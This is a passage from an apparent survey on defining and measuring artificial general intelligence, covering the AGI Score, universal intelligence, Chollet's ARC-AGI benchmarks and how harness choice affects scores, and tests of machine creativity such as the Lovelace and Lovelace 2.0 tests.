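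This list treats some abilities differently from the AGI Score. It counts factual knowledge as part of memory instead of a separate domain. It also gives metacognition its own category, whereas the AGI Score covers it mostly through tests of whether a system makes up facts. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. GPT-5 lost seven points for speed, so excluding speed would raise its score from 57 to 60 percent.

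The two lists also differ on the senses. Burnell and colleagues include vision and hearing but note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They treat text as a sense of its own, since language models receive it directly, without seeing a page. At a minimum, they require that an AGI should understand a text as well as a person who reads it.

Most of Burnell and colleagues' proposal is about how to build good tests. Each task should isolate one ability, stay private and vary in format, and some tasks should be easy for people but hard for machines. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. The scores are uncertain partly because a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, Google DeepMind also launched a public competition to create the missing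 tests. Their framework is still a plan, with example profiles for imaginary systems, while the AGI Score already has results for two real ones.

The idea of testing machines in several separate events predates both lists. In 2016 Sam Adams, Guruduth Banavar and Murray Campbell proposed the "I-athlon", a multidimensional Turing test modelled on the decathlon. They disliked the original test's reliance on deception, on judges' opinions and on language alone. They wanted events that covered different dimensions of intelligence, scored as automatically and objectively as possible, so that researchers could measure gradual progress. The I-athlon gives up Turing's criterion, since a machine that wins an event by a superhuman margin no longer resembles a person. If organisers add up the points, as in a decathlon, a strong result in one event can make up for a weak one in another, as in the AGI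 Score.

Walsh's "meta-Turing test" keeps the judges but adds a second ability, recognising machines. Every person and machine judges the others, and a machine passes only if people consistently take it for human and it can reliably identify the machines that people identify. A chatbot could no longer pass just by dodging questions. But recognising machines is a fairly specialised skill, so the test makes cheating harder without covering much more of human intelligence.

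### Whether the tests mean the same thing for machines

People who solve difficult matrix puzzles usually do well on many other mental tests, so psychologists can learn a lot about someone from a short test. Machines' abilities don't follow the same pattern. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics up to multivariable calculus but none for remembering a phone number until the next session, a profile that would suggest brain damage in a person. A test with good construct validity for people may therefore have much less for machines.

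*A Definition of AGI* accepts part of this objection. It says that reasoning tests predict people's other abilities well but may not do so for AI, which is one reason it does not give reasoning extra weight. It tries to test each narrow ability directly instead of inferring many abilities from a few tests, so it does not need to assume that abilities correlate in machines as they do in people.

Even a direct test can measure something other than its intended ability. GPT-4 reads text in chunks that often contain several letters, so it had trouble with questions like how many r's are in "raspberry". A person who couldn't answer that probably couldn't read, but GPT-4 could read and summarise an article.

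The matrix puzzles have a similar problem. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the puzzles in words instead of pictures, although the logic is the same. They also describe an engineer who enlarged the puzzles in ARC-AGI, another test of abstract reasoning, and found that models did much worse. A low score on the drawn puzzles therefore seems to reflect mainly poor vision, and someone who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that the model can't reason. Testing both versions, as the AGI Score does, is a good way to distinguish poor vision from poor reasoning, and testers could use this method for many more abilities.

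The more important question is whether the scores predict what a system can do outside the test. Burnell and colleagues expect, for example, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects. Two scored models are far too few to test such predictions. Researchers would have to score many different systems, give them all the same real work, and check whether low scores in a domain go with particular failures.

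Training data can also contain the test questions or very similar ones. Many of the tests in *A Definition of AGI* are public, including its sets of mathematics problems and logic puzzles. The paper says that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on such material, and it tells testers to rephrase questions or write similar new ones. It treats a high score on a public dataset as usually necessary for the points but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues go further and ask for private questions, plus an independent check because outsiders can't inspect them.

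Contamination affects some domains much more than others. A model may have seen a history question thousands of times in training. The tests of long-term memory storage use new material, such as a limerick the tester wrote that morning, so contamination can't help a model pass them. This makes GPT-5's full marks in mathematics easier to doubt than its zero for long-term memory storage.

The last objection is that tools can hide a missing ability. A chatbot that can't remember last week's meeting may still answer questions about it if someone pastes in the transcript, and one that often gets facts wrong can look them up. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions". To prevent them, testers ask their memory questions in a new session, often after the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and turn off external tools such as web search.

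There is also a case for leaving the built-in tools on, as Burnell and colleagues prefer. People with poor memories keep diaries, and an employer may not care whether an assistant remembers an instruction or has written it down. *A Definition of AGI* argues, however, that pasting everything into a model's working memory is slow and expensive, and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The paper would accept a built-in module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience. It is less clear whether notes that a chatbot saves and rereads later should count as memory or as a tool.

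Testers could resolve much of this disagreement by running the memory tests with and without the tools. If a system with saved notes could learn a complicated procedure and apply it correctly three weeks later, it would have the memory most jobs require, even if its unaided score stayed at zero. But if it kept finding the wrong note or misunderstanding the right one, its unaided score would better predict how it would do at work.

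## Intelligence measured as goal achievement and efficient learning

The AGI Score is based on a list of human abilities, so it is hard to apply to an intelligence organised differently from ours. Two well-known definitions do not use such a list. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence by how well a system achieves goals, and François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system learns.

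### Universal intelligence

Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", published his definition with Hutter in 2007. In its informal version, which Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, quote, intelligence is an "agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The formal version is:

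Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with rewards scaled so that no total exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
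- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments, and simple environments get the most weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. If the weights didn't shrink quickly, the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite.

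A toy version needs only three environments. In the first two, the agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers. The left lever always gives the reward in the first environment, while the rewarded lever alternates in the second. The third environment is noughts and crosses. One agent is a program written to play noughts and crosses, and the other is a simple learner that looks for patterns in its rewards. All the numbers are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

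| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Game program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Paying lever alternates | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Noughts and crosses | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The game program scores (1/4 × 0.2) + (1/8 × 0.4) + (1/32 × 1.0) = 0.131. The learner scores (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.8) + (1/32 × 0.2) = 0.331, so it is more intelligent, although it plays noughts and crosses badly.

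Nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out that it requires the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and that no general method can find this program for every environment. Even a programmer who has found the shortest program usually can't prove that it is the shortest.

The result also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure the length of programs. Suppose one language has a built-in command for noughts and crosses, so that the game takes 1 bit and the two lever environments take 4 and 5. The game program then scores 0.525 and the learner 0.181, which reverses the ranking. A program's shortest length in any two general-purpose languages differs by at most a fixed number of bits, because a programmer can write a translator from one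 to the other. But even a 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of reference machine puts the agent's score as close to the maximum as you like.

Finally, the formula doesn't specify a human level. To use it as a definition of AGI, someone would have to choose a reference human and estimate that person's score. The weights would make this comparison odd, because an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another counts for about a millionth as much. Running a household or a hospital would therefore hardly affect anyone's score. The definition is still valuable as an ideal because it combines breadth and success in one number without assuming that an intelligent agent resembles a person.

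### The anytime test

In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a practical test based on similar ideas. They replaced the infinite sum with a sample of environments, and Kolmogorov complexity with a related, computable measure that also counts a program's running time. They accepted only environments in which the agent's actions always matter, so that one early mistake can't ruin the rest of the test. They also balanced the rewards so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

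The test adapts to the agent. It begins with very simple environments that change quickly, then makes them more complex after successes and simpler after failures. It also adjusts the speed, so it can suit both a fast program and a slow animal. The examiner may stop at any time and still get a score, which is why the test is called "anytime", though a longer test gives a more reliable score.

In 2011 a group that included both researchers tried a simplified version of the test on 20 people and on Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error. Both got similar scores. Since people can do far more than Q-learning, this suggests that the simplified test missed most of what makes people intelligent. Short tests in very simple environments may never give people a chance to show that intelligence. A tester could choose richer environments, but would then need to justify the choice,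 which is the problem of the reference machine again.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defines intelligence instead as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking three things into account. Priors are what the system knows before it starts learning. Experience is the practice or data it receives. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already met. Leaving out some of Chollet's details, the measure is roughly:

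Intelligence ≈ the average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet's definition bases intelligence on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn an unfamiliar board game until each beats a good club player 80 percent of the time. If the first needs 40 practice games and the second needs four million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, even though they are equally skilled and either would suit someone who only wants an opponent. The difference matters if a rule changes, because the first system will probably need another afternoon of practice and the second may need millions more games.

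A third system might play equally well without practice because its programmers supplied the winning strategies. The formula includes priors so that such a system does not appear highly intelligent, since the intelligence that produced its strategies was mostly the programmers'.

The quantities in this formula are hard to measure. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object that Chollet gives no practical way to measure generalisation difficulty. They propose the "g-index", in which a system reads a task in English and writes a program for it by connecting ready-made blocks. Software compares this program with a reference solution without running either. The task counts as difficult if its reference program is unlike the closest programs in the system's training data. A correct program could score lower because it is built differently from the reference. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues reduce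 this risk by using a restricted language in which most tasks have one obvious solution, but this also limits which tasks the index can cover.

### Three generations of puzzles

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI, controls the quantities instead of calculating them. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with blue. The puzzles are meant to need only "core knowledge", meaning basic ideas about objects, numbers and space that almost everyone has. This limits the role of priors, the small number of examples limits experience, and a new rule for each puzzle should make memorised answers useless.

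ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as its predecessor but more complex rules. At its launch, ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit that runs the tests, reported that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, while language models without extra reasoning scored zero.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. The player has to explore, find out what its actions do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with a human baseline, the median for people who completed the same level. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more actions than that baseline.

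| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | 20% |
| Early 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best system | About 34% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | Nearly 76%; over 85% with more computing |
| March 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Public reasoning models | Below 10% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | System built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
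| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best verified model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

It took about five years for a system to pass 85 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to over 90 percent in 16 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than six months. The dates are more comparable than the scores, because competition entries and commercial models are tested on different hidden sets of puzzles.

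Slow early progress on ARC-AGI-1 supported Chollet's view that skill and intelligence are different. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score rose only to about 34 percent. Progress sped up once systems spent longer on each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the main method of 2025 as a "refinement loop", in which a system writes a candidate solution, checks it and uses the result to improve it.

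That method can be expensive. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a puzzle, while the system that scored 54 percent cost $30 a puzzle. ARC Prize told The Decoder that it publishes costs because a brute-force search with unlimited time could solve the puzzles without being intelligent.

Cost and the number of actions describe only what happens during the test, but Chollet's definition also counts what the system learned beforehand. A model trained on millions of invented grid games might seem to learn a new one very quickly. Chollet and colleagues warn that the performance of reasoning models still depends on what their training covers, and that this creates new kinds of contamination. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but it can't show how much the model has practised on similar games.

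### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains what differed. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for the model, which preserve its private reasoning from one request to the next and summarise long conversations so that it can continue from the summary.

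OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

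Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning did. With the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the improvement probably came mainly from a better record of the game.

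With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the hidden games, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which is a very large rise for two months. News reports often compare the 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two figures come from different harnesses.

Which score better represents Astra depends on what the score is for. ARC Prize defended its shared Standard harness to The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, as the fair way to compare models, which is a good argument for using it in a ranking. But the adapter's score is a better measure of what Astra can do, because the Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every move, which is rather like wiping a person's memory and leaving them a notebook. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though it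 thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games with this harness, compared with 13 percent with the official one. ARC Prize has not verified this result, and Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which the model did badly and kept the better score. Even so, the model can evidently do far better with a good method. A method supplied by people counts among a system's priors on Chollet's definition, so it raises the system's skill more than its intelligence.

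Later ARC-AGI-3 results show the same gap between harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2 in November 2026 and over 97 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, but does not name the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with an adapter and scored 70.3 percent with the Standard harness. Faisal also reports that Argon's score dropped from 97.5 to 49.8 percent with the Standard harness, and that Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score at 81.2 percent. If these figures are right, models have come close to a perfect score only without the Standard harness.

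### What a perfect score means

ARC Prize defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition includes a human standard, which Legg and Hutter's formula lacks. Astra meets that standard on these games. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to stay more efficient for longer.

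The comparison slightly favours the machine. ARC Prize paid its human testers for their time, plus $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish but no reason to save moves. For a person, trying something is often quicker than thinking about it, whereas a model can calculate a great deal between moves. The human standard is also above the average tester's level. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48 percent on the public ones.

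When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score on a benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this in September and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, although others claimed it was. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life.

The series could continue indefinitely, with a new test each time machines master the old one, which some people will call moving the goalposts. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. Chollet has suggested that the series should end when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, at which point AGI will have arrived. Like the "living benchmark" that Morris and colleagues recommend, this standard depends on how hard people search for such tasks. The judgement also depends partly on ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 work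 has had funding from five AI laboratories. When ARC Prize introduced these sponsors, it announced that an outside academic panel audits its verification process.

### Grids as text and as pictures

A person playing ARC-AGI-3 sees coloured shapes, while a model usually receives the same screen as text, a 64 by 64 grid of symbols that stand for 16 colours. The two versions contain the same information and follow the same rules, so in one sense the game is independent of modality. Legg and Hutter's definition is independent of modality in the same sense, since an observation is a string of symbols whether it comes from a camera or a keyboard.

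The format matters in practice because people and models find different formats easy. Someone looking at a picture immediately sees a red square as one object, but would struggle to find it among 4,096 numbers. A model reading the grid row by row has to recognise that two symbols 64 places apart are neighbours. In Chollet's terms, human vision supplies useful priors, but only if the puzzle comes as a picture.

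Showing screens as text also uses up memory. The official harness kept 175,000 characters, which would hold at most 42 screens at one character per square. A model could therefore lose the record of its first moves well before it finished a long game, a problem that has more to do with format than with reasoning.

Models do not necessarily do better with pictures than with text. Khoja and Hiscott found that leading models did worse on matrix puzzles that were drawn than on the same puzzles in words. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly on ARC-AGI-3 in text, had finished Pokémon FireRed from images alone. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score without screenshots, so text is no barrier for a good enough system. These results involve different games and harnesses, so they can't show how much the format matters. A better experiment would give the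 same model the same games in both formats, and would also have some people play from the number grids. Passing with text grids shows that a system can infer rules about space, but not that it can interpret images.

### Prediction and benefit

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) proposes a definition meant to apply equally to people and machines. To set aside differences in senses and movement, Chen considers AI agents that can already sense and move. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. A weather model that forecasts storms perfectly has only the first ability, while a sailor who uses the forecast to reach harbour in time also has the second.

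He compares this with six rivals, including IQ tests, reward maximisation and learning efficiency, using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. By these criteria, a good scientific definition should be close to the word's ordinary meaning, exact, useful for further research, and simple. They help explain why neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor Chollet's has settled the matter. Legg and Hutter's is extremely exact but hard to test. Chollet's has led to popular tests, but its main quantities remain unmeasured.

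Chen thinks his own definition satisfies the criteria best. But anyone scoring a system by it still has to decide which predictions matter, what counts as a benefit, and how to combine the two. Legg and Hutter tried to solve much the same problem with their weights.

Carnap's work on probability, which Chen also describes, suggests that a single definition of intelligence may be the wrong goal. Carnap concluded that people used "probability" for two separate ideas, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may be similar, since it sometimes means being able to achieve a wide range of goals now and sometimes means learning quickly.

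## How creativity is defined and tested

Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system needs original ideas, which it could lack even if it learned new games as efficiently as people do. Hassabis expects an AGI to invent theories and genres of art, while the AGI Score, which follows CHC theory, has no separate domain for creativity.

### Boden's three types

Researchers usually call an idea creative if it is both new and valuable. This excludes a random string of letters, which is worthless, and a copied recipe, which isn't new. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, uses "valuable" broadly to include ideas that are useful, beautiful, interesting or simple. The idea can be a theory, a joke or a jet engine.

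Boden distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically new if the person who thinks of it has never had it before, and historically new if nobody has. A child who works out alone that two odd numbers always add up to an even number has had a creative idea in the psychological sense but not the historical one.

Value is harder to establish because it depends on other people's judgement, which can be wrong for decades. Boden's examples are Vincent van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime, and Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands.

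She also describes three ways of producing new ideas.

| Type | What happens | Human example | Computer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining | Familiar ideas come together in an unfamiliar way | William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump | JAPE, which makes punning riddles |
| Exploring | New work follows the rules of an existing style or theory | Most of what professional artists and scientists do | Emmy, which composed music in the style of Chopin and others |
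| Transforming | A change to the rules makes new kinds of idea possible | Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, when chemists thought of organic molecules as strings | Karl Sims's program, which makes pictures by mutating its own code |

The line between exploring and transforming is not sharp, since even a trivial change to the rules allows something that was impossible before. Sims's program also shows that transforming is not enough. Its pictures could differ completely from the ones before them, but it could not keep to a style long enough to develop it.

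In 2009 Boden thought that combining ideas was the hardest of the three types of creativity for computers, although it is the easiest for people. A good combination draws on a lifetime of general knowledge, which programs lacked. One of JAPE's better jokes was "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." Language models have since learned a vast number of associations from human writing, so combining ideas is probably no longer the hardest type for machines.

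### Everyday and exceptional creativity

Boden regards creativity as part of ordinary intelligence, shown by anyone who makes a witty remark or invents a song for a baby. She repeats the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy" of saying that AI has failed because it can't match the greatest human minds, which most people can't match either.

Whether AGI needs more than everyday creativity depends on which humans it is compared with. If the standard is the median adult, an AGI has to be able to improvise a bedtime story or find a way to prop open a window, but it doesn't have to found an artistic movement. If the standard is the best expert in each field, as Hassabis proposes, it also needs that rarer kind of creativity.

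Everyday creativity is probably enough for most paid work. The rare kind matters more for predicting how far AI will change science, because AI without it would still depend on a few exceptional people for new directions.

### The Lovelace Test

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed, had no pretensions to "originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing disagreed and argued that machines can surprise us.

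In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, based a test on Lovelace's remark. They thought Turing's game encouraged programmers to build systems that trick people. A system passes their test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces something, such as a story.
2. It does so by a process that it can repeat, and not because of a hardware fault.
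3. Its designers, or other people with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how it did so.

A program that writes a moving story passes if its designers still can't account for the story after studying the program and its data thoroughly. If they can show that it chose one of 20 plots and filled in the names, it fails, however good the story is.

*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the objection that no machine could pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. According to the objection, this holds even for a system that learned from data, because its builders could work out which data it must have needed.

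Neural networks create the opposite problem. Engineers can explain in general how they trained a large model, but they usually can't trace how its billions of parameters produced a particular sentence. No model passes if the general explanation is enough, but if the designers have to trace every step, nearly every output passes, including mistakes. For example, a network that always labels one photograph of a dog "wheelbarrow" meets all three conditions if its engineers can't discover why.

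Bringsjord expected this objection. In an interview in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), he accepts that neural networks are black boxes but says that this doesn't make their results creative. In his view, AlphaGo's moves aren't creative because Go is a well-defined game for which a perfect method exists in principle. A good novel might persuade him of a machine's creativity, once he had checked that nobody had stored any of the text in the machine.

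That reply excludes the mislabelled dog only by adding a requirement about the task. Most of the evidence would then come from the novel's difficulty and quality, and the designers' inability to explain it would add little. In Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI* (2025), Georgios Mappouras, who has proposed a test of his own, points out that checking for stored passages is also impractical for a model trained on much of the internet. He adds that designers who set out to build a creative machine should not be surprised when it works.

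In an example from Boden, researchers at the University of Sussex used a process modelled on evolution to develop electronic circuits that would oscillate. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Nobody had planned this, but the team later worked out what had happened, including the effect of a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. Because the team could explain the circuit, it would fail the Lovelace Test, even though the explanation made it no less novel.

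The test therefore measures the designers' understanding more than the machine's creativity. Better methods for inspecting neural networks could turn a pass into a failure even if the network's output stayed the same.

### Lovelace 2.0

In Riedl's version, a human judge chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints for it. His example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and the girl he loves saves the world with help from a talking cat. The system passes if the judge accepts the result as a story that meets every constraint, regardless of what the designers know. A referee who knows the art form can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

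The work doesn't have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could manage, so this tests everyday creativity. Riedl thinks some tasks also test general intelligence, since writing a story takes common sense, planning and an understanding of what other people think and feel.

To compare systems, each judge starts with one constraint and adds another in every round until the system fails. If a system fails in rounds 4, 6 and 8 with three different judges, it has passed an average of 5 rounds. Riedl's formula gives 6 because it averages the rounds in which the system failed. This adds one to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

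In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass the test. A current chatbot can write the story about the aliens and the cat in seconds, and judges would need much harder constraints to find its limits. The test has no pass mark, so it can show which of two systems does better but not when either is intelligent enough to count as AGI. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) also criticises it for requiring a lot of human work.

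The number of constraints is a crude measure of difficulty, since "include a cat" is much easier than "make every sentence one word longer than the last". Riedl acknowledges that researchers may still have to find a way to measure difficulty. A story can also satisfy 20 constraints and still be completely predictable. If a judge asks for something unusual, the originality may come mostly from the judge. Lovelace 2.0 is therefore a good test of whether a system can make what people ask for, but a weaker test of whether it has ideas of its own.

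### Mappouras's threshold

*Turing Test 2.0* (Mappouras, 2025) defines general intelligence as the ability to produce new functional information. Information is functional if it lets a system do something, and non-functional if the system has it but can't yet use it.

His example is Turing's work on Enigma, the German cipher machine. Turing knew how the machine worked but couldn't decode intercepted messages quickly enough. He noticed that the messages often contained the same kinds of text, such as names and weather reports, and that searching for these made decoding much faster. The pattern was already in the messages, but it became functional only when he saw how to use it.

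A task tests creativity if the system already contains the information it needs, that information is not yet functional, and the system receives no outside help except being told whether each attempt succeeded. Learning to do one such task consistently is enough to reach the threshold, but failing doesn't prove that the system lacks general intelligence.

Mappouras asked four chatbots from early 2025 to draw a clock showing half past six. He assumed that their training data included few pictures of that time, because most clock photographs online show ten past ten or ten to three. All four could correctly describe where the hands should go, but none could draw the clock reliably, and most of their clocks showed one of those two times. When he asked for a hexagonal stop sign, three kept producing eight-sided ones. ChatGPT sometimes drew one correctly after discussion and corrections, but it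 failed again in a new chat.

The clock example clearly shows a gap between what the models can describe and what they can draw. But Mappouras admits that nobody outside the companies knows what the models saw in training. He also points out that a company could close the gap by adding more pictures of clocks to the training data, so a correct drawing by a newer model wouldn't show that it had reached his threshold.

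The requirement for lasting success also mixes creativity with memory. A chatbot that can't carry memories between chats would lose any discovery it made. A composer with severe amnesia who invented a new style every morning and forgot it by evening would fail for the same reason, though few people would call the composer uncreative.

A simpler example suggests that the threshold may also be too low. Suppose a short program has to open a lock with a three-digit code. It can list all 1,000 possible codes but isn't given the correct one. It tries them in order, gets feedback only on whether each attempt worked, and saves the code that opens the lock. It can then open the lock every time. The program seems to satisfy all three rules, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent.

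Mappouras could reply that a list of every possible code doesn't really contain the right one, or that the program could already open the lock because it had a search method. But Turing also had methods before he noticed the pattern in the messages. Without a precise way to tell when information becomes functional, two examiners could apply the same rules to the same machine and reach different results.

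### Comparing models with people

Most experiments on creativity in language models use tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible.

Software scores the second task by estimating how far apart each pair of words is in meaning, averaging the distances and multiplying by 100. If the list had only three words, with "cat" and "dog" 0.3 apart and each 0.9 from "theorem", the average would be 0.7 and the score would be 70. People averaged 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, an early study of GPT-4.

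*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, using data from 100,000 people. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the study, in which GPT-4 beat people on the word task. People did better in creative writing, measured by how well a text brings together distant ideas.

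The difference between those two results is plausible because the word task tests novelty but hardly tests value. A program that picked ten nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well, since most words have little to do with one another. A writer has to find distant ideas and give the reader a reason to connect them.

Other comparisons find that models do about as well as ordinary people but not as well as the best people. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults and with professional actors on a word-association test. The leading models matched the average adult. The highest score was 0.850 for a person and 0.825 for a model. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* also describes a 2023 experiment with the Alternative Uses Task in which 9.4 percent of people were more creative than the most creative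 chatbot.

The evidence is inconsistent, however. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) lists some studies in which people do better and others in which machines do. It attributes the contradictions partly to differences in procedure and in people's motivation, and to the rapid improvement of the models. Several of the studies also used few people. The paper recommends separating more creative people from less creative ones, which would make it clearer whom the machines are being compared with.

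Larger models may not keep improving at these tasks. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gave the ten-noun task to 35 models, from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, and ran each one 700 times. It concluded that gains shrink as models grow. The task leaves little room for improvement, since there is a limit to how unrelated ten words can be, so the result is weaker evidence about stories or scientific ideas.

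Experiments with pictures usually test whether people can recognise a machine's work and how much they like it. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, tested 46 Polish participants with a background in cognitive or computer science. They chose which picture in each of five pairs OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had made, and also judged three pictures individually. Under some conditions they did no better than chance. They also rated four other pictures, two by AI and two by people, and liked the AI pictures about as much as the human ones.

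Seventeen pictures are too few to support a general claim about AI art, and only four of them were rated for how much people liked them. OpenAI had also chosen which DALL-E 2 pictures to publish, so people had already done part of the creative work by deciding which results were good. Such selection seems to have mattered in an earlier experiment Gajewska describes, which used poems by GPT-2, an old language model. When a person had picked the best of the machine's poems, readers could not reliably tell them from human ones.

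Prejudice can affect judgements of value too. In another experiment Gajewska describes, people rated paintings as more beautiful, novel and meaningful when they believed a person had made them. A fair comparison therefore has to hide who made each work.

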